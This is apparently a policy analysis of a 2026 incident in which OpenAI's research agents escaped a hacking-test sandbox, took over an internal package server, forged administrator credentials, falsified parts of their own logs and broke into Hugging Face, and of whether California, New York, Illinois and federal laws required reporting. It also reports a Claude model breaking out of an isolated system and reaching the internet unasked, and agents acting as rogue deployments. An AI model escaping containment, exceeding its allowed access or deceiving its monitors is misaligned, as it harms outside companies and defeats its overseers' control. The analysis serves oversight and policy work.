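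OpenAI's security controls for models at the High level cover both internal and external adversaries, but several are designed for human insiders. Employees must log in with multi-factor authentication on managed devices, and their access depends on their job. These checks do little to stop an agent already running inside the company with whatever credentials its developer gave it.

OpenAI had given many of its agents a shared credential so that they could install software. That credential was all they needed to leave notes for one another in May, and in June a flaw let them turn it into administrator credentials. OpenAI removed it in early July, but agents then found other flaws in the same package server.

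Ordinary security principles do apply to this problem. The framework calls for least privilege (granting only the access a task requires) and for isolating workloads from one another. A credential that let supposedly isolated agents write files where others could read them fits badly with both. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that principles like these made it impossible to evaluate how secure the company was. The incidents support that criticism, because OpenAI had endorsed the right principles and still left this gap.

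A model could also do harm without leaving the company. METR's pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026 concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", though not to make them highly robust. These are groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. If they ran on the company's own machines, a security standard concerned only with the theft of weights would not address the problem, because no weights would have been stolen.

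OpenAI's new security plan is better suited to this kind of insider. It assumes that an agent might take control of any single workload, service or machine. Risky code must run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the computer underneath, and behind two independent layers of network controls. High-risk workloads get no internet access except through a restricted service that supplies stored copies of online material. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its models to test these defences regularly. Most of these measures would also slow down a human intruder. OpenAI describes some of the measures as still in progress.

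Control over the weights did help after the attack, but it lets a company shut a model down only if the company knows where all the copies are. OpenAI locked down the research model's weights and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the model. But on 29 July it had to shut down another version from the same model family that it had not identified earlier.

### How misuse filters hindered the victim

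Safeguards against misuse also made it harder for Hugging Face to investigate the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack log, which had more than 17,000 events, with frontier models from commercial providers. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' filters blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

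Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the providers. According to Bailey, OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the agents that carried out the attack, and its commercial filters then blocked the victim when it tried to understand the attack.

Bailey argues that defenders need powerful models they can control, and that the United States should therefore have more capable open-weight models. A company in Hugging Face's position could use such a model while keeping the attacker's data and any stolen credentials on its own systems. But attackers can download these models too, and the developer cannot ban someone who runs a model privately. Hugging Face itself drew a more limited lesson, advising defenders to have a suitable model ready before an incident. It said its experience was not an argument against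 safety measures on hosted models.

Vetted access might solve the problem with less risk. OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber after the attack. A provider can use an identity check to establish that the person submitting malicious code is investigating a break-in, but not to predict how a model will behave. Vetting helps in an emergency only if it happens beforehand, though, and a company that doesn't expect an attack may never apply.

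## Why did California's SB 53 not require a report of the Hugging Face intrusion?

SB 53 covers models that escape human control as well as misuse, but the state office that receives incident reports concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. The main obstacle was that nobody died or was injured, and no public estimate puts the damage near a billion dollars.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was written by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final text for a hearing on 11 September 2025, called the approach "very light-touch". The law requires companies to disclose how they handle severe risks but sets no standard for how well they must handle them.

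### Which companies and dangers the law covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. A company can therefore come under the law before it releases anything. Several duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, counted five companies above both thresholds in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

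The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The statute, as CounselStack, a legal database, reproduces it, gives three routes to such an incident. The model could:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
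- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons route is mainly about misuse. The law covers cyberattacks by a model acting alone more clearly than those by a criminal using a model. A draft from July 2025 covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who closely directs a model through a break-in may therefore fall outside it. The legislature did consider loss of control, so an oversight there does not explain why the law required no report in July 2026.

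| Duty | When it applies | Effect on the July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier safety framework | At all times, for large developers | OpenAI had to follow its own published rules |
| Publish a transparency report | When a developer makes a new model available to outsiders | None for the research model behind most of the agents |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, for large developers | A later summary might mention the intrusion, in confidence |
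| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Only if the intrusion met the definition |
| Protect whistleblowers | When an employee who manages such risks reports a serious danger or a violation | Little: contractors and many other staff fall outside |

The 15-day report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and the 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable authority. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

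The incident report is the only disclosure duty triggered by a particular event. The summaries of internal risk are the closest substitute, because they cover models that a company has not released. But they summarise the company's own assessments of catastrophic risk, so a company that rated the risk as low would not necessarily have to describe a break-in. The law also does not define "internal use", so a company could argue that a test does not count as internal use.

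The framework duty depends on what the company has promised. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to unreleased models only "in some cases", and a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in 2025 that a company could promise to do almost nothing. It added that SB 53 does not require a company to mitigate even a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use, which is true unless the company's framework promises to reduce such a risk.

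Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, from January 2026, found that the law met three of ten principles partially, five vaguely and two not at all. Some of the principles, such as the handling of training data, have little to do with containment. But the analysis noted that the law did not require real-time monitoring. Six months later, OpenAI was running its hacking tests without the monitors it used elsewhere.

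OpenAI's employees could in theory have reported the intrusion to the state, even though the company did not have to. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who disagreed with the decision of 27 June to let the test continue would be protected only if the job included assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer would also need reasonable cause to believe that there was a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI had broken the law. SB 53 does not protect the staff of outside firms such as Irregular, which built Anthropic's tests.

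### Four kinds of reportable incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

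The provision on weights does not help, because the agents had no need to take any model's weights and nobody suffered an injury.

The provision on loss of control also did not apply, because no one was physically injured. The law does not define loss of control, but the intrusion would meet most ordinary definitions, because for three days hundreds of agents did something OpenAI had forbidden, and OpenAI did not know. A company may therefore not have to report an escaped model that steals a million people's passwords, even though it would have to report one that breaks one person's arm.

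The intrusion also fit two of the three ways the law says a catastrophe could happen, since it was a cyberattack without human oversight and the agents had evaded OpenAI's control, but the harm was too small. The definition of catastrophic risk includes the thresholds of 50 casualties and a billion dollars. Those thresholds would have no purpose if, as a lawyer could argue, a catastrophic risk "materialises" as soon as a model evades control and does any harm.

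The serious argument for a duty to report depends on the deception provision, because it is the only one that requires neither an injury nor an enormous loss.

### Was a hacking test "designed to elicit this behavior"?

Early coverage said OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion because it happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated in July that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

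The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on particular test programs through particular flaws. KQED made the same distinction elsewhere in its article, noting that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test or break into another company.

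The exclusion makes sense because developers provoke deception in order to study it, and they shouldn't have to file a report each time an experiment works. It clearly covers Anthropic's tests in which a model must complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. KQED described a harder case from April, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then also worked out a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for.

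SB 53 excludes conduct in "the context of an evaluation", but this exclusion probably does not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's best argument that it does would be that the phrase is broad, and that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to see how well they could defeat computer security, which includes sandboxes. On that reading, though, the exclusion would cover anything a model did during a hacking test, including to other companies. Developers would then never have to report deception during the tests in which their models are most dangerous. The argument also would not cover the first warning, on 8 May, when an agent attacked OpenAI's package server during a training run rather than an evaluation.

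### Would falsified logs count?

Some of the agents did practise deception, since they falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

A developer relies on such records to monitor its agents, and a false entry misleads any automated scorer or security engineer who reads it. The agents meant to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed was checking for cheating. The law covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which suggests that an attempt is enough, even if the control does not exist.

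On the other hand, a test's scorer is arguably not one of the safety controls the legislature had in mind. The agents were trying to pass, and they openly described their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read, so it is odd to say they deceived OpenAI.

The agents' abuse of credentials might better fit the term "deceptive technique". By 19 July, they were able to forge administrator credentials for OpenAI's own systems. A forged credential misrepresents who is asking for access in order to defeat a control. But the statute does not settle whether a computer system can be deceived, so it is unclear whether forging a credential counts.

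The hardest condition to meet is the last, that the deception occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, the agents' most dangerous conduct was largely separate from their most deceptive conduct. The attack on Hugging Face showed what the agents could do, but it involved little deception of OpenAI. The falsified records were deceptive, but METR described them as obvious tests of the method. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a few altered log entries are no evidence about the chance of a billion-dollar disaster.

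The opposing view is that the state should judge the episode as a whole, because hundreds of agents that cooperate, break into a company and experiment with altering the evidence are more alarming than agents that do only one of these things. But the statute gives no baseline for "increased", so a company that already considered its models dangerous could say that the incident had not changed its estimate of the danger.

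The deception provision therefore did not clearly require a report, but it came closer to requiring one than the public discussion suggested. OpenAI could have filed a report as a precaution, since the law sets no penalty for an unnecessary one. Anthropic's break-ins are easier to classify and appear to fall outside all four provisions, because nobody was injured and Anthropic has not reported that Claude deceived it to get around its controls.

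### What the state said

The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing about the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told the committee that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In the remarks Pho quoted, Snow did not say which condition was not met. The hearing took place 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their accounts, so Snow may not have known about the falsified records.

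OES later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. This is partly fair, because criminals attack AI companies as they attack other companies, and an emergency office doesn't need to know about every stolen password. The expert report that Newsom had commissioned also recommended starting with a narrow set of harms.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the attackers were the AI company's own models. A rule limited to such cases would be easy to write and probably wouldn't produce more reports than the state office could handle. Bouke's audit found few published incidents, and Anthropic's search of its own records found few serious ones. There may be many more unpublished incidents, which would give the state more reason to require reports.

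Voluntary disclosure is an unreliable substitute for a duty to report. OpenAI disclosed this intrusion within a day of connecting it to its own test, but Mission Local noted that the public learned of another OpenAI incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May, only when Reuters reported it in September. A report to OES would, however, have been less public than OpenAI's disclosure. CounselStack's text of the reporting section exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides only for an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

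The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Until the first annual summary appears, outsiders cannot tell whether companies have had no incidents to report or have failed to report them, because the reports are secret.

### How the injury requirement got into the bill

The bill as it stood in July 2025 would very probably have covered the intrusion. An earlier edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, sets out that text. A company had to report a loss of control that caused "death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property". Hugging Face had credentials stolen and private code copied, and had to investigate and repair its systems, so it would be hard to argue that its property was not damaged. The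 July text also required companies to report unauthorised access to weights even if no one was hurt, and deception even if it did not demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk.

Those conditions changed in amendments dated 5 September 2025, a week before the final votes. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns", partly by limiting some incidents to those that cause actual harm. Other changes removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took companies' assessments of internal risk out of public view. At least one change broadened the bill, lowering the casualty figure for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50.

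It is not known who asked for the injury requirement. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic had given technical assistance, and Wiener had held talks with TechNet, an industry association. But Wiener could not recall many of the details less than two weeks later, and his office said it could not explain the amendments or say who had made them.

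Critics at the time focused on stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, warned of misuse, since a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute added that weights leaving a company could also be a sign of lost control. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* (tlevin, 2025) pointed out that the same change had been made to the loss-of-control provision, but this attracted less attention. No model was then known to have attacked an outside company, so legislators may not have seen how much the words "or damage to rights in money or property" could matter.

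### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress had called its underlying concerns "hypothetical".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that June. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident", even if no one had been harmed. Such incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. A summary of the final bill on the legal blog Inside Global Tech lists the same kinds of incident. The intrusion fits both descriptions well, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's sandbox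 had failed.

A further condition was that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. In the June text, critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes committed by a model on its own. OpenAI might have argued that the intrusion revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it. That argument is weak for the period of the attack, when agents held stolen credentials for a company that supplies models and data to much of the AI industry. Wiener is probably right, although the wording left OpenAI some room to disagree.

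SB 1047's shorter deadline could have made more difference than its wider definition. OpenAI's responders had discovered by 5 July that agents had taken over the package server. If that counted as a critical failure of controls, SB 1047 would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under SB 53's 15-day limit, a report of the same discovery would not have been due until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own. A state office might not have been able to do much in three days, but it could at least have asked why OpenAI was about to restart the tests.

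Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, made a broader claim for the vetoed bill, telling Mission Local that it would have let the state begin mandatory audits and required companies to take steps to prevent such incidents. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. That requirement alone would not have helped in June, because OpenAI was able to stop the test and decided not to. More relevant is that developers would have had to describe in writing when they would order a shutdown, since OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have lacked a clear rule.

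Newsom had other objections to SB 1047. In his veto message, he argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same focus, and the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion belonged to one of the largest developers.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stronger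 cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and while the legislature was amending SB 53, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom to warn against a patchwork of state rules. It had reversed its position by 15 July 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois on the company's behalf. Hugging Face had cut off OpenAI's agents two days earlier, but OpenAI did not yet know.

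The proposed definition would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion and at least some of Anthropic's break-ins, and the word "could" might extend it to failed attempts. But it applies only to attacks on third parties, so it would leave out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package server in June, which was the best warning anyone had, and the break-in to OpenAI's credential store in July. The quoted request is also for monitoring, and a duty to monitor does not by itself oblige a company to tell the state what it finds. California would still have had to rewrite the definition of a critical safety incident.

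*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the objection that such rules could protect OpenAI from competition. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said that smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. But SB 53 covers only companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which few small companies can afford, and the legislature could limit the monitoring duty to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The objection would become stronger if the legislature later extended the duty to companies with less revenue. Kimura accepted that the rules could both favour OpenAI and be necessary.

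### What California did next

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the legislature did not widen the definition of a reportable incident. On 9 September Newsom signed two bills on independent checks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813, which sets up a voluntary framework for organisations that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Good auditors might find a weak sandbox before a model does, but neither bill would have required OpenAI to report anything.

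A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law does provide for an annual review by the state's Department of Technology, starting in 2027. That review concerns the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can make recommendations about who the law covers, but the law does not require it to reconsider which incidents developers must report. OES cannot widen that list by regulation, so the legislature would have to do it.

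This limits what better administration can achieve. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, advises California on how to implement SB 53. Like *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), it treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Its advice addresses questions such as which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort incident information by importance. It also concludes that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

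SB 53 failed an important test by its own standard in July. The law was meant to generate evidence about AI risk, but it gave the state no right to a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, one of the most informative incidents of the year. Sorting reports well will matter if the state receives many, but it won't help the state learn about incidents that nobody is required to report.

On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, to change this. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's threshold, a less definite position than OES took. AB 1 would extend incident reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. It would cut the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Developers would have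 to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally, and OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

AB 1 would also place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. Under SB 53, the company whose model misbehaved decides whether the event qualifies, and the evaluators would address this weakness, which no definition can fix. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorsed it but expected its sponsors to fix some technical problems. Mowshowitz also noted that it would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 and that the state's Department of Justice is a co-sponsor. The legislature has not yet voted on it.

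## Would New York's, Illinois's or the proposed federal rules have applied?

Of the three state frontier laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would probably require a developer to report such an attack within 72 hours, but it would give the government much less power to respond.

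Bailey claimed that the attack would not have triggered reporting under any of the three state laws. For New York and Illinois, this was true in July because their reporting duties had not started. Whether a similar attack in 2027 would trigger reporting there depends on how closely the two states copied California, where a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### What New York gave up

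New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The text of June 2025 would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. It gave large developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident". Apart from actual critical harm, this meant any of four things:

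- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Such an event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

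New York's wording on autonomous behaviour matches that of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, and the intrusion fits it for the same reasons. New York's further condition was easier to meet, because an incident only had to reveal an increased risk, not cause one. Hundreds of agents had just chosen their own target and broken into it, so OpenAI could have made only a weak argument that an attack with limited damage is poor evidence of the chance of a billion-dollar one.

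The amendment removed most of this. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version replaced much of the text with California's. California's list of reportable incidents has no entry for autonomous behaviour or failed controls. The closest entry is loss of control, which must cause death or injury to be reportable. The amendment did add California's provision on models that deceive their developers, but it is doubtful that the agents' conduct met it.

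The final Act kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days, but the deadline applies only to incidents that qualify. MultiState also notes that the final Act has lower fines and no third-party audits or whistleblower protections.

The amended Act also dropped a ban that could have covered models used inside a company, and relies on disclosure instead. The 2025 text prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use. Evaluations were exempt, so the ban would not have stopped OpenAI's hacking test, but it could have applied to a company that used the same model to work on its own code.

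New York's law also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which could matter for unreleased models. It would clearly cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. It would cover the internal research model that ran most of the agents only if OpenAI had developed or run it at least partly in New York.

### Illinois adds auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Act's definitions and thresholds closely track those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that only "certain" unauthorised access to model weights counts as an incident, which suggests Illinois kept California's conditions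 about harm. Both summaries suggest the same result for an escape that injures nobody.

As in California, the law includes the possibility of a model escaping. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) lists escape from a developer's control among the routes to a catastrophic risk. But an escape counts only if it leads to mass casualties or enormous damage, so a company must plan for an escape and yet may not have to report one.

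Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents. A company in Hugging Face's position could file a report, although Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI said so.

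The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so they could catch a developer that promised to isolate its tests and didn't. They would have less to check if the developer had made no such promise. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

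So Bailey's claim will probably hold for most harmless escapes in 2027, but it is too strong for deception. A model that falsified its records to get around real safety monitoring might meet the fourth part of California's definition, and the same part of any law that copied it, even if nobody was hurt.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. The draft ran to 269 pages and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

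Much of the dispute concerned preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thought the draft was the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

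The new bill's sponsors kept the draft's part on frontier models, narrowed the preemption, added a power to suspend a model, and cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. But they left out the draft's protections for whistleblowers. An employee could report an incident to the government, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

A supporter quoted in Trahan's press release, archived by Capitol Releases, said a model breaking out of its developer's testing environment was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill's printed text dates from 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors must have written most of it before they knew about the attack.

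### Four triggers, three without harm

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from California's list of critical safety incidents and removes the injury requirement in both places where it appears. A developer would have to report:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
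- loss of control of a frontier model
- a model's deception of its developer, on the same conditions as in SB 53.

Only the provision on materialised risk requires that anyone suffer harm. The deception provision keeps California's difficult condition about catastrophic risk, but that condition matters less than in California because a developer that has lost control of a model must report it whether or not the model deceived anyone.

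The duty applies to anyone who crosses the same computing threshold as in SB 53, regardless of revenue. It clearly covers unreleased models, since each report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The exception for evaluations applies only to deception, so a developer would still have to report a loss of control that happened during a test.

The bill never defines "loss of control". The phrase could mean that a model has left the sandbox its developer put it in or, more narrowly, that the developer can no longer stop the model. The text gives some support to the narrower reading, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses a different phrase, a model "evading control". A lawyer could argue that Congress would have repeated that phrase if it had meant the same thing.

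The choice of reading would have determined whether the government heard about OpenAI's problem before or after the attack. The 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On the broad reading, OpenAI would have had to report this before the end of May, six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It would have had to file another report by 30 June, after the alert of 27 June.

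On the narrow reading, OpenAI could have said in both cases that it had a faulty package server and could stop the run at any time. It might then have had no duty to report until 20 July, when it found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files. The report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the public announcement. The duty would still have had some value, because OpenAI could not have chosen to stay silent.

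The Anthropic break-ins are harder to classify, because Claude did not have to break out of anything, and Anthropic could have stopped Claude but did not know it needed to. A definition that covered any unauthorised action against an outside party would settle such cases.

California's expert report warns that overly broad criteria bury useful reports, and the broad reading could have this effect. The bill's sponsors could address this problem by requiring a report only when a model gets past a security barrier or reaches a system outside the company. The number of reports would then depend mainly on how well developers isolate their tests.

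The reporting duty also depends on what the developer knows, so a company that doesn't monitor its tests will learn of fewer incidents and have fewer to report. The bill would partly address this problem for the largest companies by requiring their outside assessors to judge their monitoring.

### What the outside assessors would check

The bill adds two higher tiers of duties, based on revenue and AI spending over three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an annual audit of its compliance. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months.

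These verification organisations have a harder job than the auditors. They judge whether a company's framework is good enough, including for models used only inside the company, and the company has to give them access to its staff, records and systems. Their standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is so open that two competent assessors might easily disagree.

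The bill's rules for frameworks still reflect concern about misuse. A developer must set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and protect its models' weights from unauthorised transfer. It must also explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and its framework must cover all its frontier models. But the bill doesn't require a developer to measure what its models tend to do, or to keep a model under test away from other people's computers.

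In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, sought to address the second gap by adding language on containment in response to the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such language could do more to prevent an escape than anything in the original text, since a report is written only after a barrier has failed.

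### Seeing much and acting on little

Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill requires them to include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves further details to later regulations. For most incidents, the Under Secretary could do little more than read the report, because the bill gives the office no general power to demand documents or question staff.

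Outside an emergency, the bill's best tool is an extra assessment. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order a very large developer to have its verification organisation examine what had changed. This could have been useful in OpenAI's case, because METR and OpenAI had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked. The assessors could recommend fixes, and the company would have to say what it planned to do. The bill penalises companies for failing to respond but not for rejecting the recommendations, although it allows regulations that specify when corrective action becomes mandatory.

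The Secretary of Commerce would have a separate power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophe are the same as in SB 53.

The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the Secretary can issue the order first. It lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. A company can ask for a hearing, where the government must show adequate evidence. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison.

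An order would suit a misbehaving model well because, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A similar internal rule could have helped OpenAI in July, when it shut down its research model and then found a related version still in use four days later.

The Secretary probably could not have used the power in time. The facts known in late June, a message board and a compromised server, hardly amounted to an impending disaster. The case for using the power would have been stronger during the attack, because agents held credentials for a company that much of the AI industry relies on. But neither the government nor OpenAI knew then that the agents were OpenAI's. By the time OpenAI found out, it had already stopped the test.

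The bill may allow more than this suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this would require the Secretary to show that a real chance of disaster existed now, not that a disaster was close. OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical might be enough to show that. I doubt a Secretary would rely on this reading, because a court would probably want to give the word "imminent" some effect.

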